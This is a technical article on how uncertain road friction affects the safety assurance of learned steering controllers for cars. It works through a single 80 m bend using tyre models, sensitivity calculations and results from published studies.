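# Safety Assurance of Learned Steering Controllers Under Uncertain Road Friction

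## Learned steering and the friction of the road

A learned steering controller steers a car using a neural network or another model trained on data. Friction limits the forces between the tyres and the road that turn the car. The friction coefficient, μ, is the largest horizontal force a tyre can exert on a given surface, divided by the vertical load on the tyre. It varies with the weather, the surface and the tyre, and ordinary cars have no sensor that measures it directly. Anyone who wants to show that the controller is safe therefore has to account for uncertainty in μ.

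### One bend

To follow a circle of radius R at speed v, a car must accelerate towards the centre at v²/R. On a flat bend with a radius of 80 m, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) must therefore accelerate at 5 m/s², and only the tyres can supply the sideways force. A car of mass m needs a force of 5m newtons, and friction can provide at most μmg, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The mass cancels, so μ must be at least 5/9.81, or 0.51.

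On dry asphalt with μ = 0.8, the tyres can produce 7.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration, and the car takes the bend with about a third of its grip unused. On ice with μ = 0.2, they can produce only 1.96 m/s², and the tightest circle the car can follow at 20 m/s has a radius of 204 m. The car would have to enter the bend at 12.5 m/s or less to get round it, which no steering command can correct for because a controller that only steers does not set the speed.

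*Feasibility of Using Friction Indicators to Improve Winter Maintenance Operations and Mobility* (Al-Qadi, Loulizi and colleagues, 2002) reproduces a friction scale that Finland uses for winter roads. The right-hand column below gives the highest speed, √(μgR), at which a car could hold the 80 m bend in each band.

| Road surface | Friction coefficient | Highest speed on the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Bare and dry | 0.45–1.00 | 18.8–28.0 m/s |
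| Bare and wet | 0.30–0.44 | 15.3–18.6 m/s |
| Rough packed ice and snow | 0.25–0.29 | 14.0–15.1 m/s |
| Tightly packed snow | 0.20–0.24 | 12.5–13.7 m/s |
| Icy | 0.15–0.19 | 10.8–12.2 m/s |
| Wet ice | 0.00–0.14 | 10.5 m/s at most |

Other sources agree about the two ends of the scale. The Finnish consultancy Teconer (2022) gives 0.80 ± 0.10 for a dry road and 0.20 or less for hard ice. *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) reports 0.10 as the usual figure for a locked wheel sliding on ice, though its tests found that friction differed by large percentages between tyres, temperatures and kinds of ice.

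Friction values for wet roads are much less settled. On the Finnish scale, a wet road has too little friction for the car to take the bend at 20 m/s. A Japanese winter scale in the same report starts its wet band at 0.45. In *Experimental Study on Road Friction Variation and Stopping Distance Uncertainty*, Karyotakis, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured about 1.02 on wet asphalt, twice what the bend requires. These figures need not contradict each other, because the two scales serve winter road maintenance, while Karyotakis and colleagues tested summer tyres on high-friction pavement at a proving ground. They calculated μ from the distance the car travelled under full anti-lock braking. Results also vary with the instrument, and Al-Qadi and colleagues describe trials at a NASA site in which friction testers disagreed by as much as 50 percent. Knowing only that the road is wet is therefore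 little help in predicting whether the car will stay on this bend, although knowing that it is icy is enough to predict that the car will leave it.

*Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* (Lex, 2015) cites earlier work that gives road condition by far the largest influence on available friction. Measuring μ on the straight before a bend would help, but the estimation methods that *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) analyses need driving near the limit of grip. During gentle driving on a straight, the tyres use so little of their grip that the car moves nearly the same way on asphalt and on snow.

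### The single-track model

The calculation above treats the car as a point. To include steering, engineers commonly use the single-track model, or bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, ignores body roll, and takes the forward speed $v_x$ as given. Two motions remain: the sideways velocity $v_y$ and the yaw rate $r$, which is how fast the car rotates about a vertical axis. For small angles,

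$$m(\dot v_y + v_x r) = F_f + F_r, \qquad I_z \dot r = l_f F_f - l_r F_r$$

$$\alpha_f = \delta - \frac{v_y + l_f r}{v_x}, \qquad \alpha_r = -\frac{v_y - l_r r}{v_x}$$

$$F_i = C_i\,\alpha_i \quad \text{up to the limit} \quad |F_i| \le \mu F_{z,i}, \qquad i = f, r$$

The top line is Newton's law for sliding sideways and for rotating. $F_f$ and $F_r$ are the sideways forces at the front and rear axles, $l_f$ and $l_r$ the distances from the centre of mass to those axles, and $I_z$ the yaw inertia, the car's resistance to being spun. The second line gives the slip angles. A slip angle is the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it travels, and it produces the tyre's sideways force. In the last line that force grows in proportion to the slip angle, with stiffness $C_i$, until it reaches the friction coefficient times the vertical load $F_{z,i}$. A tyre at that limit is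 in saturation, and more steering adds no force. (Real tyres approach the limit along a curve.)

The steering angle δ of the front wheels appears only in the front slip angle $\alpha_f$. A steering controller can therefore act on the car only by changing $\alpha_f$, and it loses that influence once the front tyres saturate. The simulated sedan in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* has a mass of 1669 kg and a yaw inertia of 1356 kg m². On the 80 m bend its tyres would have to supply about 8,300 N of sideways force, but on ice with μ = 0.2 they can supply only about 3,300 N. In the equations, the axles share the sideways force in a steady turn in the same proportion as the weight, so each axle needs the same friction coefficient of 0.51.

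The steering angle for a steady turn is δ = L/R + α_f − α_r, where L is the distance between the axles, R is the radius of the turn, and α_f and α_r are the front and rear slip angles. With L = 2.7 m, the geometric part, L/R, is 1.9 degrees, and the remainder, α_f − α_r, depends on the tyres.

Friction is one of several quantities in these equations that nobody knows exactly on a given drive. Passengers and luggage change the mass, the yaw inertia and the load on each axle. Tyre stiffness differs between tyres and changes as they wear. The wheels move some time after a steering command, and at 20 m/s the car travels 2 m during a delay of a tenth of a second. Mass cancelled out of the calculation that gave 0.51, but it still has some effect, because Lex shows that the friction coefficient falls as the load on a tyre rises.

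The shape of the road also affects how much friction a car needs. In *The relationship between connected and autonomous vehicles, and skidding resistance*, Bullas, Andriejauskas and colleagues (2020) illustrate how braking, gradient and crossfall (the sideways tilt of the road) alter the forces on a car. On the 80 m bend, a 5 percent tilt towards the inside lowers the required friction from 0.51 to 0.45, and the same tilt towards the outside raises it to 0.57. On a road with μ = 0.5, the car therefore has enough friction only when the bend tilts inwards.

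### What a controller takes in and puts out

A hand-designed steering controller is a formula or procedure whose parts an engineer chose for stated reasons. *Model-Structured Neural Networks to Control the Steering Dynamics of Autonomous Race Cars* (Piccinini, Mungiello and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula that the winning team used in the 2024 Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League. It adds four terms: the geometric angle L/R, a correction for the car's tendency to run wide, a correction for braking and accelerating, and a constant offset for asymmetries in the car. Engineers tune a few constants and can say what each is for.

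Their learned alternative has 160 adjustable numbers. Its inputs are the sideways acceleration, forward acceleration and speed that a separate program plans for the next 0.45 seconds, in steps of 0.05 seconds, and its output is one steering angle. Training adjusted the 160 numbers to make the output match the angles measured during one lap of a real race car. On a second lap, faster and on different tyres, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.10 degrees, compared with 0.26 for the winning team's formula and 0.22 for a general-purpose network of about the same size. The error was lower partly because Piccinini and colleagues built the steady-turn relation above into their network, which left less to learn from the data.

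The network does not take friction as an input. It learned how much steering went with how much acceleration on that track, with those tyres. If the planner requested 5 m/s² on ice, the network would return roughly the angle that works on a dry circuit, and the car would not turn as planned. The hand-designed formula has the same gap because it has no friction term either, but learning makes the gap harder to locate. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) simulates hand-designed controllers that each assume one fixed friction coefficient on a 2,411 m track where the true value varies between 0.3 and 1.0. The controller that assumed 0.6 crashed after 262 m. An engineer who investigates that crash can find the 0.6 and change it. In a network, the corresponding assumption is spread over all the learned parameters,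 so the engineer has to infer it from the network's behaviour.

Piccinini and colleagues' network only tracks a path that other software chooses. Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* describes an earlier network with a similar role, which researchers trained on 200,000 trajectories from a physical model and on driving data from a racetrack and an icy test track. On the racetrack, it performed about as well as a physics-based controller without using an explicit friction value. The researchers stressed that it does not perform well in conditions outside its training data.

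A camera-driven controller maps images to a steering angle, so a single network finds the lane, chooses a line and follows it. Images carry some evidence about friction, such as snow on the road, but thin ice can look like a wet surface. Testing is also harder because the images have to agree with the physics. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *muSync-GS* that existing methods can add snow to a driving video without changing the car's motion, so the road looks slippery but the car moves as it would on a good one. Their system derives both the road's appearance and the tyre friction from the same precipitation figure, although its vehicle model covers braking and pitching, not steering. They also note that real data from slippery roads are expensive and potentially dangerous to collect. Both kinds of network are therefore likely to have the fewest examples where friction matters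 most.

### From steering error to safety

The error of 0.10 degrees comes from comparing the controller's output with a recording, where a wrong answer at one moment has no effect on the next. On a road, a car that turns slightly too little ends up slightly to one side, and the next command has to start from that position. The controller and the vehicle form a closed loop, each responding to the other over time. Piccinini and colleagues leave closed-loop tests to future work. This is a serious limit for questions about friction, because a recording contains only the friction of the day it was made. To find out what the same controller would do on a slipperier surface, someone has to let it drive in a simulator or on a track.

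Closed-loop driving produces a trajectory, and a safety margin reduces that trajectory to a number: the distance from failure, which turns negative when failure occurs. Suppose the lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.8 m. A car in the middle has 0.85 m on either side, so a natural margin is

$$M = \min_t \,\bigl(0.85 - |e(t)|\bigr)$$

where e(t) is the car's distance in metres from the centre of the lane at time t. On the icy bend the tyres fall short of the required acceleration by 3.04 m/s². Even if the controller draws the full available force from the first instant, the car drifts outwards by roughly ½ × 3.04 × t² metres, and M turns negative after about 0.75 seconds, or 15 m. Starting from the inner edge of the lane would buy another 0.3 seconds.

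The choice of margin affects what a test can reveal. On a road with μ = 0.52, an ideal controller keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and M stays at a comfortable 0.85 m. But grip utilisation, the fraction of its maximum available force that a tyre is using, is 98 percent. A slightly higher speed would put the car off the road, and a margin measured in metres does not show this.

Safety assurance gives people good grounds to believe that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It usually produces a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and published standards govern much of its content. The stated use includes an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds in which the automated system is meant to work. A developer could exclude icy bends at 20 m/s from that domain, but would then have to show that the car recognises ice in time to slow down.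 The developer cannot reasonably blame the steering controller for a bend that no controller could hold. Failures count against the controller only at friction values above 0.51, where a good steering command existed and the controller gave a different one.

### Four questions about the same bend

Fix the controller, the car, the speed and the bend, and let only friction vary. The margin then becomes a function M(μ), and people who ask whether the controller is safe under uncertain friction may mean any of these:

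- Does a small change in friction alter the outcome? The answer is the derivative dM/dμ at one chosen value, such as μ = 0.9. This derivative is the sensitivity of the margin to friction.
- Does the controller fail somewhere in a range, say from 0.55 to 1.0? One value with M(μ) < 0 settles it.
- Is the controller safe everywhere in that range? Now M(μ) ≥ 0 has to hold for every value, including all those that nobody tried.
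- Does the answer hold on a real road?

These are easy to confuse. With an ideal controller and the simple tyre limit above, M equals 0.85 m at every friction value over 0.51 and drops sharply below it. The sensitivity is therefore exactly zero at both μ = 0.9 and μ = 0.6. Someone who computed only that derivative could wrongly conclude that friction does not matter on this bend, even though snow can lower it below 0.51. A search that finds a failure at 0.58 shows that the controller is unsafe somewhere in the range, but a thousand successful runs do not show that it is safe at the friction values between those tested. Showing that requires a mathematical argument that covers the whole interval.

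Even a complete proof would apply only to the model, which is a car with two wheels, a known mass and one friction value for the entire bend. On a real surface, friction can vary from place to place. Karyotakis and colleagues braked repeatedly on packed snow in northern Sweden, which the testers prepared between sets of runs. With the same type of tyre and a starting speed of around 55 km/h, they measured an average friction coefficient of 0.41 in one area and 0.34 in another.

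## How friction limits the force of a tyre

As a tyre's slip angle grows, its sideways force rises more and more slowly towards a limit of the friction coefficient μ times the vertical load F_z. Friction begins to affect the car where the force starts to level off, while the car still has grip in reserve.

### From sticking to sliding

A car tyre touches the road over a patch about 0.1 m long. Each piece of tread lands at the front of the patch, sticks to the road and travels to the back. If the wheel points slightly away from its direction of travel, the rubber bends further sideways as it moves back, and pushes back harder. When the angle between the two directions, called the slip angle, is small, nearly all of the tread sticks from front to back, so doubling the angle doubles the force. In this range, the force depends on the stiffness of the rubber and hardly at all on friction. In the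 tyre models of *Two-dimensional FrBD friction models for rolling contact* (2026), the equations for small slip contain no friction parameters.

A piece of tread slides when the sideways force on it exceeds μ times the load it carries. The load is light at both ends of the contact patch and the rubber bends most at the back, so sliding starts at the rear edge. As the slip angle grows, the sliding zone spreads forwards and the force curve flattens. Once the zone reaches the front edge, the whole patch slides and the tyre is saturated. Ordinary car tyres typically reach their largest sideways force at 6 to 10 degrees of slip on a good surface.

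### Three models of the curve

The brush model, also known in one common form as the Fiala model, turns this picture into a formula. It represents the tread as a row of independent elastic bristles on a rigid tyre body. Svendenius (2007), in *Tire Modeling and Friction Estimation*, derives it for a load that follows a parabola along the patch. Let s be the slip (the tangent of the slip angle) and C the cornering stiffness, which is the initial slope of the force. The whole patch slides once s reaches 3μF_z/C. With θ as the slip divided by that value,

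$$\theta = \frac{C s}{3\mu F_z}, \qquad F = \underbrace{C s\,(1-\theta)^2}_{\text{sticking}} + \underbrace{\mu F_z\,(3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3)}_{\text{sliding}} = \mu F_z\left(1-(1-\theta)^3\right)$$

up to θ = 1, and F = μF_z beyond it. θ is also the fraction of the patch's length that slides. Researchers still use this formula for driving at the limit, for instance in *At the Limit* (2026), which applies it to a small-scale drifting car.

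The previous section's linear model with a hard cap has no such bend, because its force is the smaller of Cs and μF_z.

The Magic Formula, which Hans Pacejka proposed, is a curve that engineers fit to measurements without deriving it from the physics of the patch:

$$F = D \sin\bigl(c \arctan(Bs - E(Bs - \arctan Bs))\bigr)$$

B sets the stiffness, c the shape, D the peak force and E the curvature. *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) cites recommended values of c = 1.3 for sideways force and a peak of 0.7 to 1.3 times the load on a dry road, or up to 2 times for racing tyres. With c = 1.3 and E below 1, the force falls towards 89 percent of its peak at very large slip, whereas in the other two models it stays flat. One reason the force can fall is that rubber can grip less once it slides. *Bare and stretched string tyre models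 with distributed FrBD dynamics* (2026) simulates a tyre with a friction coefficient of 1.0 for sticking and 0.7 for sliding, and this difference gives the sideways force a peak.

The straight-line part is adequate only for gentle cornering. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites one study that accepts a linear tyre model below 0.4 g of sideways acceleration and another that accepts it only below 0.2 g. *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (2026) discards everything above 4 m/s² before fitting a linear stiffness. The 80 m bend at 20 m/s needs 5 m/s², or 0.51 g, which exceeds all three limits. A fixed threshold in g is also a rough guide, because in the brush model the departure from the straight line depends on grip utilisation. For example, 0.4 g is moderate cornering at μ = 1.0 but impossible at μ = 0.3.

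### How much force a change in friction costs

Suppose the slip stays fixed while μ changes. Then dθ/dμ = −θ/μ, and differentiating the brush formula gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mu} = F_z\left(1-(1-\theta)^3\right) - 3F_z\,\theta(1-\theta)^2 = F_z\,(3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3)$$

The result is the same as Svendenius's expression for the vertical load on the sliding part of the contact patch. A small increase in friction increases the force from each sliding bristle in proportion to the load on it, but does not change the force from the bristles that stick.

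The car in the bend can be modelled as one tyre in steady cornering. It needs a force of 0.51F_z on any surface, so θ = 1 − (1 − 0.51/μ)^(1/3). The slip angles below assume a stiffness of C = 20F_z per radian. The last column gives the slope of the force curve, C(1 − θ)², as a percentage of its initial value. A lower slope means the tyre gains less force from a little more slip.

| μ | θ | Slip angle | ∂F/∂μ | Gain from more slip |
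|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.21 | 1.8° | 0.12 F_z | 62% |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 2.0° | 0.20 F_z | 51% |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 2.4° | 0.45 F_z | 28% |
| 0.52 | 0.73 | 3.3° | 0.82 F_z | 7% |
| 0.51 | 1 | 4.4° | 1.00 F_z | 0% |

At μ = 1.0, about a fifth of the contact patch slides. This part is at the rear edge, where the load is light, so it carries only 12 percent of the weight. For the 1669 kg sedan, lowering μ by 0.01 then reduces the tyre force by about 19 N out of the 8,300 N that the bend requires. The same drop reduces it by about 74 N at μ = 0.6 and by about 160 N at the limit. Extrapolating from the dry-road figure would therefore understate the loss on a slippery road.

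These changes are hard to detect from the steering angle. If the front and rear tyres have the same stiffness relative to their loads, both slip angles grow equally and cancel out of the steady-turn relation δ = L/R + α_f − α_r. The front wheels are steered 1.9 degrees at both μ = 1.0 and μ = 0.6, but the car points 0.6 degrees further into the bend at the lower friction.

In the capped linear model, the force before saturation is Cs, which does not depend on μ. The derivative of the force with respect to μ is therefore zero until the tyre saturates, and then jumps to F_z. On this bend, the model gives a slip angle of 1.5 degrees and a derivative of zero at every friction value above 0.51. The zero derivative in the previous section was due as much to this tyre model as to the ideal controller.

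In the Magic Formula, the sensitivity of force to friction depends on how the engineer includes μ. The obvious way is to make the peak D proportional to μ and leave the other parameters unchanged. (*RAGE* (2026), which presents a grip estimator for race cars, treats D as an indicator of friction, and in its simulations the estimated D fell with μ.) Changing D alone scales the whole curve, including the initial slope, so the derivative of force with respect to μ is F/μ. At μ = 1.0 that is 0.51F_z, more than four times the brush value. If the engineer also adjusts B to keep the initial slope fixed, the derivative drops to about 0.10F_z, taking c = 1.3 and E = 0. Both versions can have the same force curve at μ = 1.0, so the engineer cannot tell from a good fit to dry-road data which sensitivity is right.

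The answer depends on whether a slippery surface also lowers the initial slope. According to Jacobson's *Vehicle Dynamics Compendium* (2019), more friction raises the limit and leaves the slope constant or slightly higher. Svendenius measured braking on several surfaces, using a truck that pressed an extra wheel onto the road and braked it until it locked. For a winter tyre under a load of 4 kN, the initial slope of the braking force was 25 times the load on dry asphalt, 28 on wet asphalt, 14 on snow and 6 on ice. Jacobson's rule roughly fits the change from dry to wet asphalt, although the slope rose slightly, but it fails for snow and ice. These figures are for braking, and cornering stiffness need not change by the same amount. Still, the brush value of 0.12F_z looks reasonable for small changes on one pavement and is probably too low for a change from asphalt to snow.

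### Braking and steering share the same grip

Everything so far concerns a tyre that only corners. A tyre that brakes or drives at the same time has less sideways force available. If it grips equally well in all directions, its forward or backward force F_x and its sideways force F_y must satisfy

$$F_x^2 + F_y^2 \le (\mu F_z)^2$$

Engineers call this limit the friction circle. Jacobson notes that an ellipse may describe real tyres better, because the tread pattern and the flexible tyre body behave differently in the two directions. The sideways force still available during braking is √((μF_z)² − F_x²). *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* uses this form in its planning layer.

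On the bend at μ = 0.6, the tyres can produce 5.9 m/s² in total. Braking gently, at 1 m/s², still leaves 5.8 m/s² for cornering. Braking at 3 m/s² leaves 5.06 m/s², barely more than the 5 m/s² the car needs. Braking at 4 m/s² leaves only 4.3 m/s², so the car runs wide until it has slowed enough to take the bend with that smaller force.

*Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) uses this reduced capacity in the brush formula in place of μF_z. With this substitution, ∂F/∂μ, taken at fixed slip and braking force, rises from 0.45F_z to about 1.0F_z when the car brakes at 3 m/s² at μ = 0.6. The effect of friction on a steering controller therefore depends heavily on braking, even when other software operates the brakes.

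In the extreme case, as Svendenius points out, a locked wheel produces force only along the direction in which it slides, so turning it does not steer the car. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels rolling partly for this reason.

### What saturation does to the car

In the single-track model, both axles reach their limit together in a steady turn. On a real car, small differences in tyres, load or braking determine which axle reaches its limit first, and the consequences are very different depending on which one does.

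If the front tyres saturate first, the car understeers, meaning it turns less than the steering angle implies and runs towards the outside of the bend. Adding steering angle no longer tightens the turn and can even make the understeer worse. *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (Djeumou, Goh and colleagues, 2023) lists a fall in force beyond the peak among the basic properties that a tyre model should reproduce. On such a tyre, a controller that steers more whenever the car drifts outward reduces the force that turns the car, and the useful correction is to steer less. Jacobson describes how human drivers get some warning, because the torque at the steering wheel peaks before the sideways force does. A controller gets that warning only if steering torque is one of its inputs.

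If the rear tyres saturate first, the car oversteers. The front force turns the car into the bend more strongly than the rear force can resist, so the yaw rate grows and the tail swings outwards. The front tyres still respond, so the controller can steer out of the bend to reduce the front force and stop the rotation, but it must do so before the car has turned too far. A car can still be controlled while its rear tyres are saturated. In *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting* (Broadbent, Weber and colleagues, 2024), an automated Toyota Supra drifted around a circle of 15 m radius with a target angle of 40 degrees between its heading and its direction of travel. That car could use drive torque and front brakes as well as steering.

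Tyre wear can shift the balance of grip between the front and rear axles. *Mission Performance* (2026) estimates the grip of each axle separately while an autonomous race car drives. After more than 250 km on the same tyres, the estimates indicated more understeer than the initial guess, which assumed equal peak grip at the front and rear.

### Why one friction number is a simplification

The friction coefficient μ depends on both the tyre and the surface. On snow, Svendenius found 0.40 for a winter tyre and 0.26 for a summer tyre, both at 4 kN. On ice, those two tyres gave about 0.08 and a studded tyre gave 0.16. The winter tyre's force on snow was still rising at 40 percent slip, so it had no clear peak to use as the limit.

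Water changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. Svendenius's summer tyre lost little grip on wet asphalt (1.1 against 1.2 when dry), but its force peaked at a lower slip than the brush model predicts and fell faster afterwards. Deeper water is more dangerous because the tread has to press it out of the contact patch as the tyre rolls. Higher speed leaves less time for this and worn grooves leave less room, so μ cannot be corrected for depth, speed and wear separately. At worst, the tyre rides up on the water and loses nearly all its grip.

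Heating a tyre can raise or lower its grip. The race car in *Mission Performance* gained grip as its tyres warmed. In the drifting tests by Broadbent and colleagues, the car with a conventional brush-model controller slid slowly outwards during the run, which they link to friction falling as the tyres heated. Both findings fit if rubber grips best at some intermediate temperature, with the race tyres below it and the drifting tyres above it.

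Finally, the left and right wheels can stand on different surfaces, and grip on the outer side matters more in a bend because the outer wheels carry more of the car's weight. If a car's centre of mass is 0.55 m above the road and its left and right wheels are 1.55 m apart, the outer wheels carry about 68 percent of its weight when it corners at 5 m/s². This bend requires a sideways force of 0.51 times the car's weight. With μ = 0.8 under the outer wheels and ice at μ = 0.2 under the inner ones, the tyres can supply at most 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.61 times the weight, so the car can hold the bend. With the ice on the outside, the average friction coefficient is still 0.5, but the tyres can supply only 0.39 times the weight and the car cannot hold the bend.

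## How learned controllers cope with friction they cannot measure directly

Developers have four main ways to prepare a learned steering controller for roads of different friction. They can train it on many friction values, give it a short record of the car's recent motion, supply an estimate of μ from another program, or build the equations of the car and its tyres into the network. Many controllers combine several of these. Most rely on the car's own motion for evidence about friction, but ordinary driving provides very little.

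### What ordinary driving reveals about friction

The slip angle a car needs in a bend depends on friction, but the effect is tiny unless the tyres are using much of the available grip. The table compares two surfaces at the same sideways acceleration, using the brush model from the previous section with the same stiffness of 20F_z per radian.

| Sideways acceleration | Slip angle at μ = 1.0 | Slip angle at μ = 0.6 | Difference |
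|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.30° | 0.31° | 0.01° |
| 2 m/s² | 0.63° | 0.67° | 0.04° |
| 3 m/s² | 0.98° | 1.09° | 0.11° |
| 4 m/s² | 1.38° | 1.63° | 0.25° |
| 5 m/s² | 1.82° | 2.41° | 0.60° |

In gentle driving at 1 m/s², an estimator would have to detect a difference of a hundredth of a degree. At 5 m/s² the difference is about 75 times larger, but a car on the μ = 0.6 surface is already using 85 percent of its grip. Snow and ice may be easier to recognise than these figures suggest, because the calculation keeps the initial slope fixed, while Svendenius measured a much lower one on those surfaces.

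Lex used a model of the whole car to compute the derivatives of quantities such as speed, yaw rate and wheel rotation with respect to the friction coefficient μ (the next section explains such calculations). The simulations combined cornering with braking and accelerating, and held the car to the same accelerations at each friction value. Wheel speeds were the most sensitive to friction. In cornering, the derivatives for the front wheels grew about a thousandfold as sideways acceleration rose from 1 to 7 m/s². At a forward acceleration of only 0.4 m/s², the derivatives hardly changed above μ = 0.4, so the car's motion could not give a reliable estimate of friction in that range.

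The yaw rate gave almost no information about friction. In one simulated drive with up to 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the yaw-rate curves for μ = 0.5 and μ = 1.0 were nearly identical, while the sideways velocities clearly differed. This is expected because in a steady turn the yaw rate equals the sideways acceleration divided by the speed, whatever the surface. Ordinary cars measure yaw rate but not sideways velocity, so a network that receives only speed, steering angle and yaw rate lacks much of the evidence about friction.

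Steering torque can give a controller an earlier sign of low friction, as it does human drivers. When the rear of the contact patch slides, the centre of the sideways force moves forwards and its lever arm shortens. In the brush model, the resulting torque is proportional to μF_zθ(1 − θ)³ and peaks at θ = 1/4, when the tyre is using 58 percent of its grip. On the 80 m bend at 20 m/s, the torque is past its peak on any surface with μ below about 0.88. The peak is less distinct in a real car because suspension geometry also adds torque.

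### Training over many friction values

The simplest design draws a different friction coefficient for each simulated training drive. The network receives its usual inputs, such as the path ahead, the speed and the position in the lane. If none of these depends on friction, the network cannot infer it, and training can only find one response that works acceptably across the whole range.

For steering alone, that compromise can be quite good. If the front tyres are a fifth less stiff than the rear ones, the brush model gives steering angles on the 80 m bend of 2.4° at μ = 1.0, 2.5° at μ = 0.6 and 2.7° at μ = 0.52. A network that always returned 2.5° would be nearly right over most of this range, and corrections based on lane position could remove much of the remaining error.

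The compromise is much worse if the controller also sets the speed. The highest speed on this bend is 28.0 m/s at μ = 1.0 and 17.7 m/s at μ = 0.4. Without evidence about friction, a controller must either take the bend at 17.7 m/s even on dry asphalt or leave the road whenever μ is 0.4.

Training also covers only the range that the developer chose. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing*, collected 70 minutes of simulated driving, ten minutes at each of seven friction values from 0.4 to 1.0. They trained a network to predict the car's motion. A model predictive controller then used the network to simulate thousands of command sequences and combined the best ones. At six friction values between the training values, the network's typical error was 0.014 m/s in sideways velocity and 0.012 rad/s in yaw rate. These errors were smaller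 than on held-out parts of the original data, probably because the original data included deliberate slides. The test is good evidence that the network can interpolate between friction values, but it is no evidence of how accurate the network would be on ice at μ = 0.2.

Even with accurate predictions, the simulated car stayed on the track with only one of the four versions of the command-choosing program. The three existing versions, using the same network, all failed by the third corner, where the friction coefficient μ was 0.75. The new version completed all six corners, including one with μ = 0.45.

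### Inferring friction from recent motion

The network that Kim, Park and colleagues trained also receives a short history of the car's speeds, yaw rate and commands. This history shows how strongly the car responded to recent commands. If a given steering angle turned the car less than it would on dry asphalt, the network can adjust its next prediction, even if none of its internal variables corresponds to μ.

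Spielberg, Brown and colleagues published an early example in *Science Robotics* in 2019. Their network, the Stanford one from the first section, learned from simulated trajectories and from real driving at Thunderhill Raceway in California and near the Arctic Circle. According to Stanford News, the researchers tested it at Thunderhill in an automated Volkswagen GTI. There it matched the physics-based controller, whose lap times over ten trials in another car were comparable to those of a skilled amateur driver. In simulation, the network did better than the physics-based controller on both high and low friction, and did particularly well when a drive mixed the two. The real-car result covers only one racetrack, and the result for changing friction comes from a simulator.

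Spielberg, Brown and Gerdes followed this in 2022 with a paper on model predictive control under unknown friction. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee, 2026) describes both papers' approach as training on dry and snow-covered roads and predicting the car's motion from past states and commands.

Their own controller uses history without training a network. It stores recorded drives, finds those that resemble the most recent driving, and predicts the future as a weighted combination of them. This makes it possible to measure how much the history helps. The table gives the controller's median position error in simulation when predicting one second ahead from one second of history.

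| Recorded data available | True μ = 0.5 | True μ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From the correct friction value only | 12.7 cm | 23.6 cm |
| From both friction values | 18.8 cm | 24.6 cm |
| From the wrong friction value only | 42.5 cm | 51.7 cm |

With both sets of data, using the history worked nearly as well as knowing the friction when μ was 1.1, but clearly less well when μ was 0.5. Beerwerth and colleagues also calculated the friction value implied by the predictions during laps of a simulated racetrack. On the sections where friction mattered most, the implied value was 0.77 where the true value was 0.5, and 0.96 where it was 1.1. The controller thus overestimated the grip on the slippery part, which is the dangerous kind of error. This is probably because a large cornering force rules out low friction, whereas a modest force is possible on either surface.

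On that racetrack, the controller with both sets of data had a median distance of 13.7 cm from the intended line, compared with 13.3 cm for a conventional controller that used tyre parameters midway between the two surfaces. But low tracking error is poor evidence that a controller has learned the right friction. In the μ = 0.5 zone, the version with data from the wrong surface tracked best, because all versions cut the two sharp corners and its overestimate of grip happened to make it cut them less.

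Beerwerth and colleagues also tested physical 1:18-scale cars, using plain rubber tyres for high friction and film-covered tyres for low friction. On the film-covered tyres, the median tracking error was 1.5 cm with data recorded on those tyres, 1.6 cm with data from both types and 3.0 cm with data from the plain tyres alone. Each run used one type of tyre, so friction did not change abruptly during a run. The method also depends heavily on having recorded data at the speeds the car will drive. On a simulated Nürburgring, the full-scale car completed its laps with speed capped at 20 m/s. Without the cap, 68 percent of the planned speeds exceeded those in the recorded data, and the controller failed.

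### Supplying an explicit friction estimate

A separate program can estimate μ and give it to the network as an input. The network can then learn a different response for each friction value, and engineers can check the estimate separately from the controller. However, any error in the estimate is passed on to the controller. If the true value is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.6, a speed planner would allow 21.7 m/s on the 80 m bend, which requires 20 percent more force than the tyres can supply.

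*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation* (2025) distinguishes cause-based methods, which observe the road with cameras, laser scanners or microphones, from effect-based methods, which estimate friction from the car's response. Cause-based methods are useful for classifying the surface but usually give only a coarse friction value. The wet-road figures in the first section ranged from 0.30 to about 1.02, so correctly identifying a wet road still leaves most of the uncertainty about its friction. Effect-based methods tend to be more accurate, but they depend on car and tyre parameters that change.

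Lex tested an effect-based estimator on a real car. The estimator compares the measured force at each wheel with the force that a tyre model predicts for many candidate values of μ, and gives more weight to the candidates that fit. The ranges below cover several versions of the estimator. The true values of μ were about 1 on the dry road and 0.3 on the icy one.

| Manoeuvre | Mean absolute error in μ |
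|---|---|
| Accelerating at 4.5 m/s² on a dry road | 0.03–0.17 |
| Braking at 4.5 m/s² from dry road onto ice | 0.06–0.10 |
| Braking at 2 m/s² from dry road onto ice | 0.30–0.36 |
| Braking at 3 m/s², wheel on the icy side | 0.16–0.20 |
| Braking at 3 m/s², wheel on the dry side | 0.60–0.65 |

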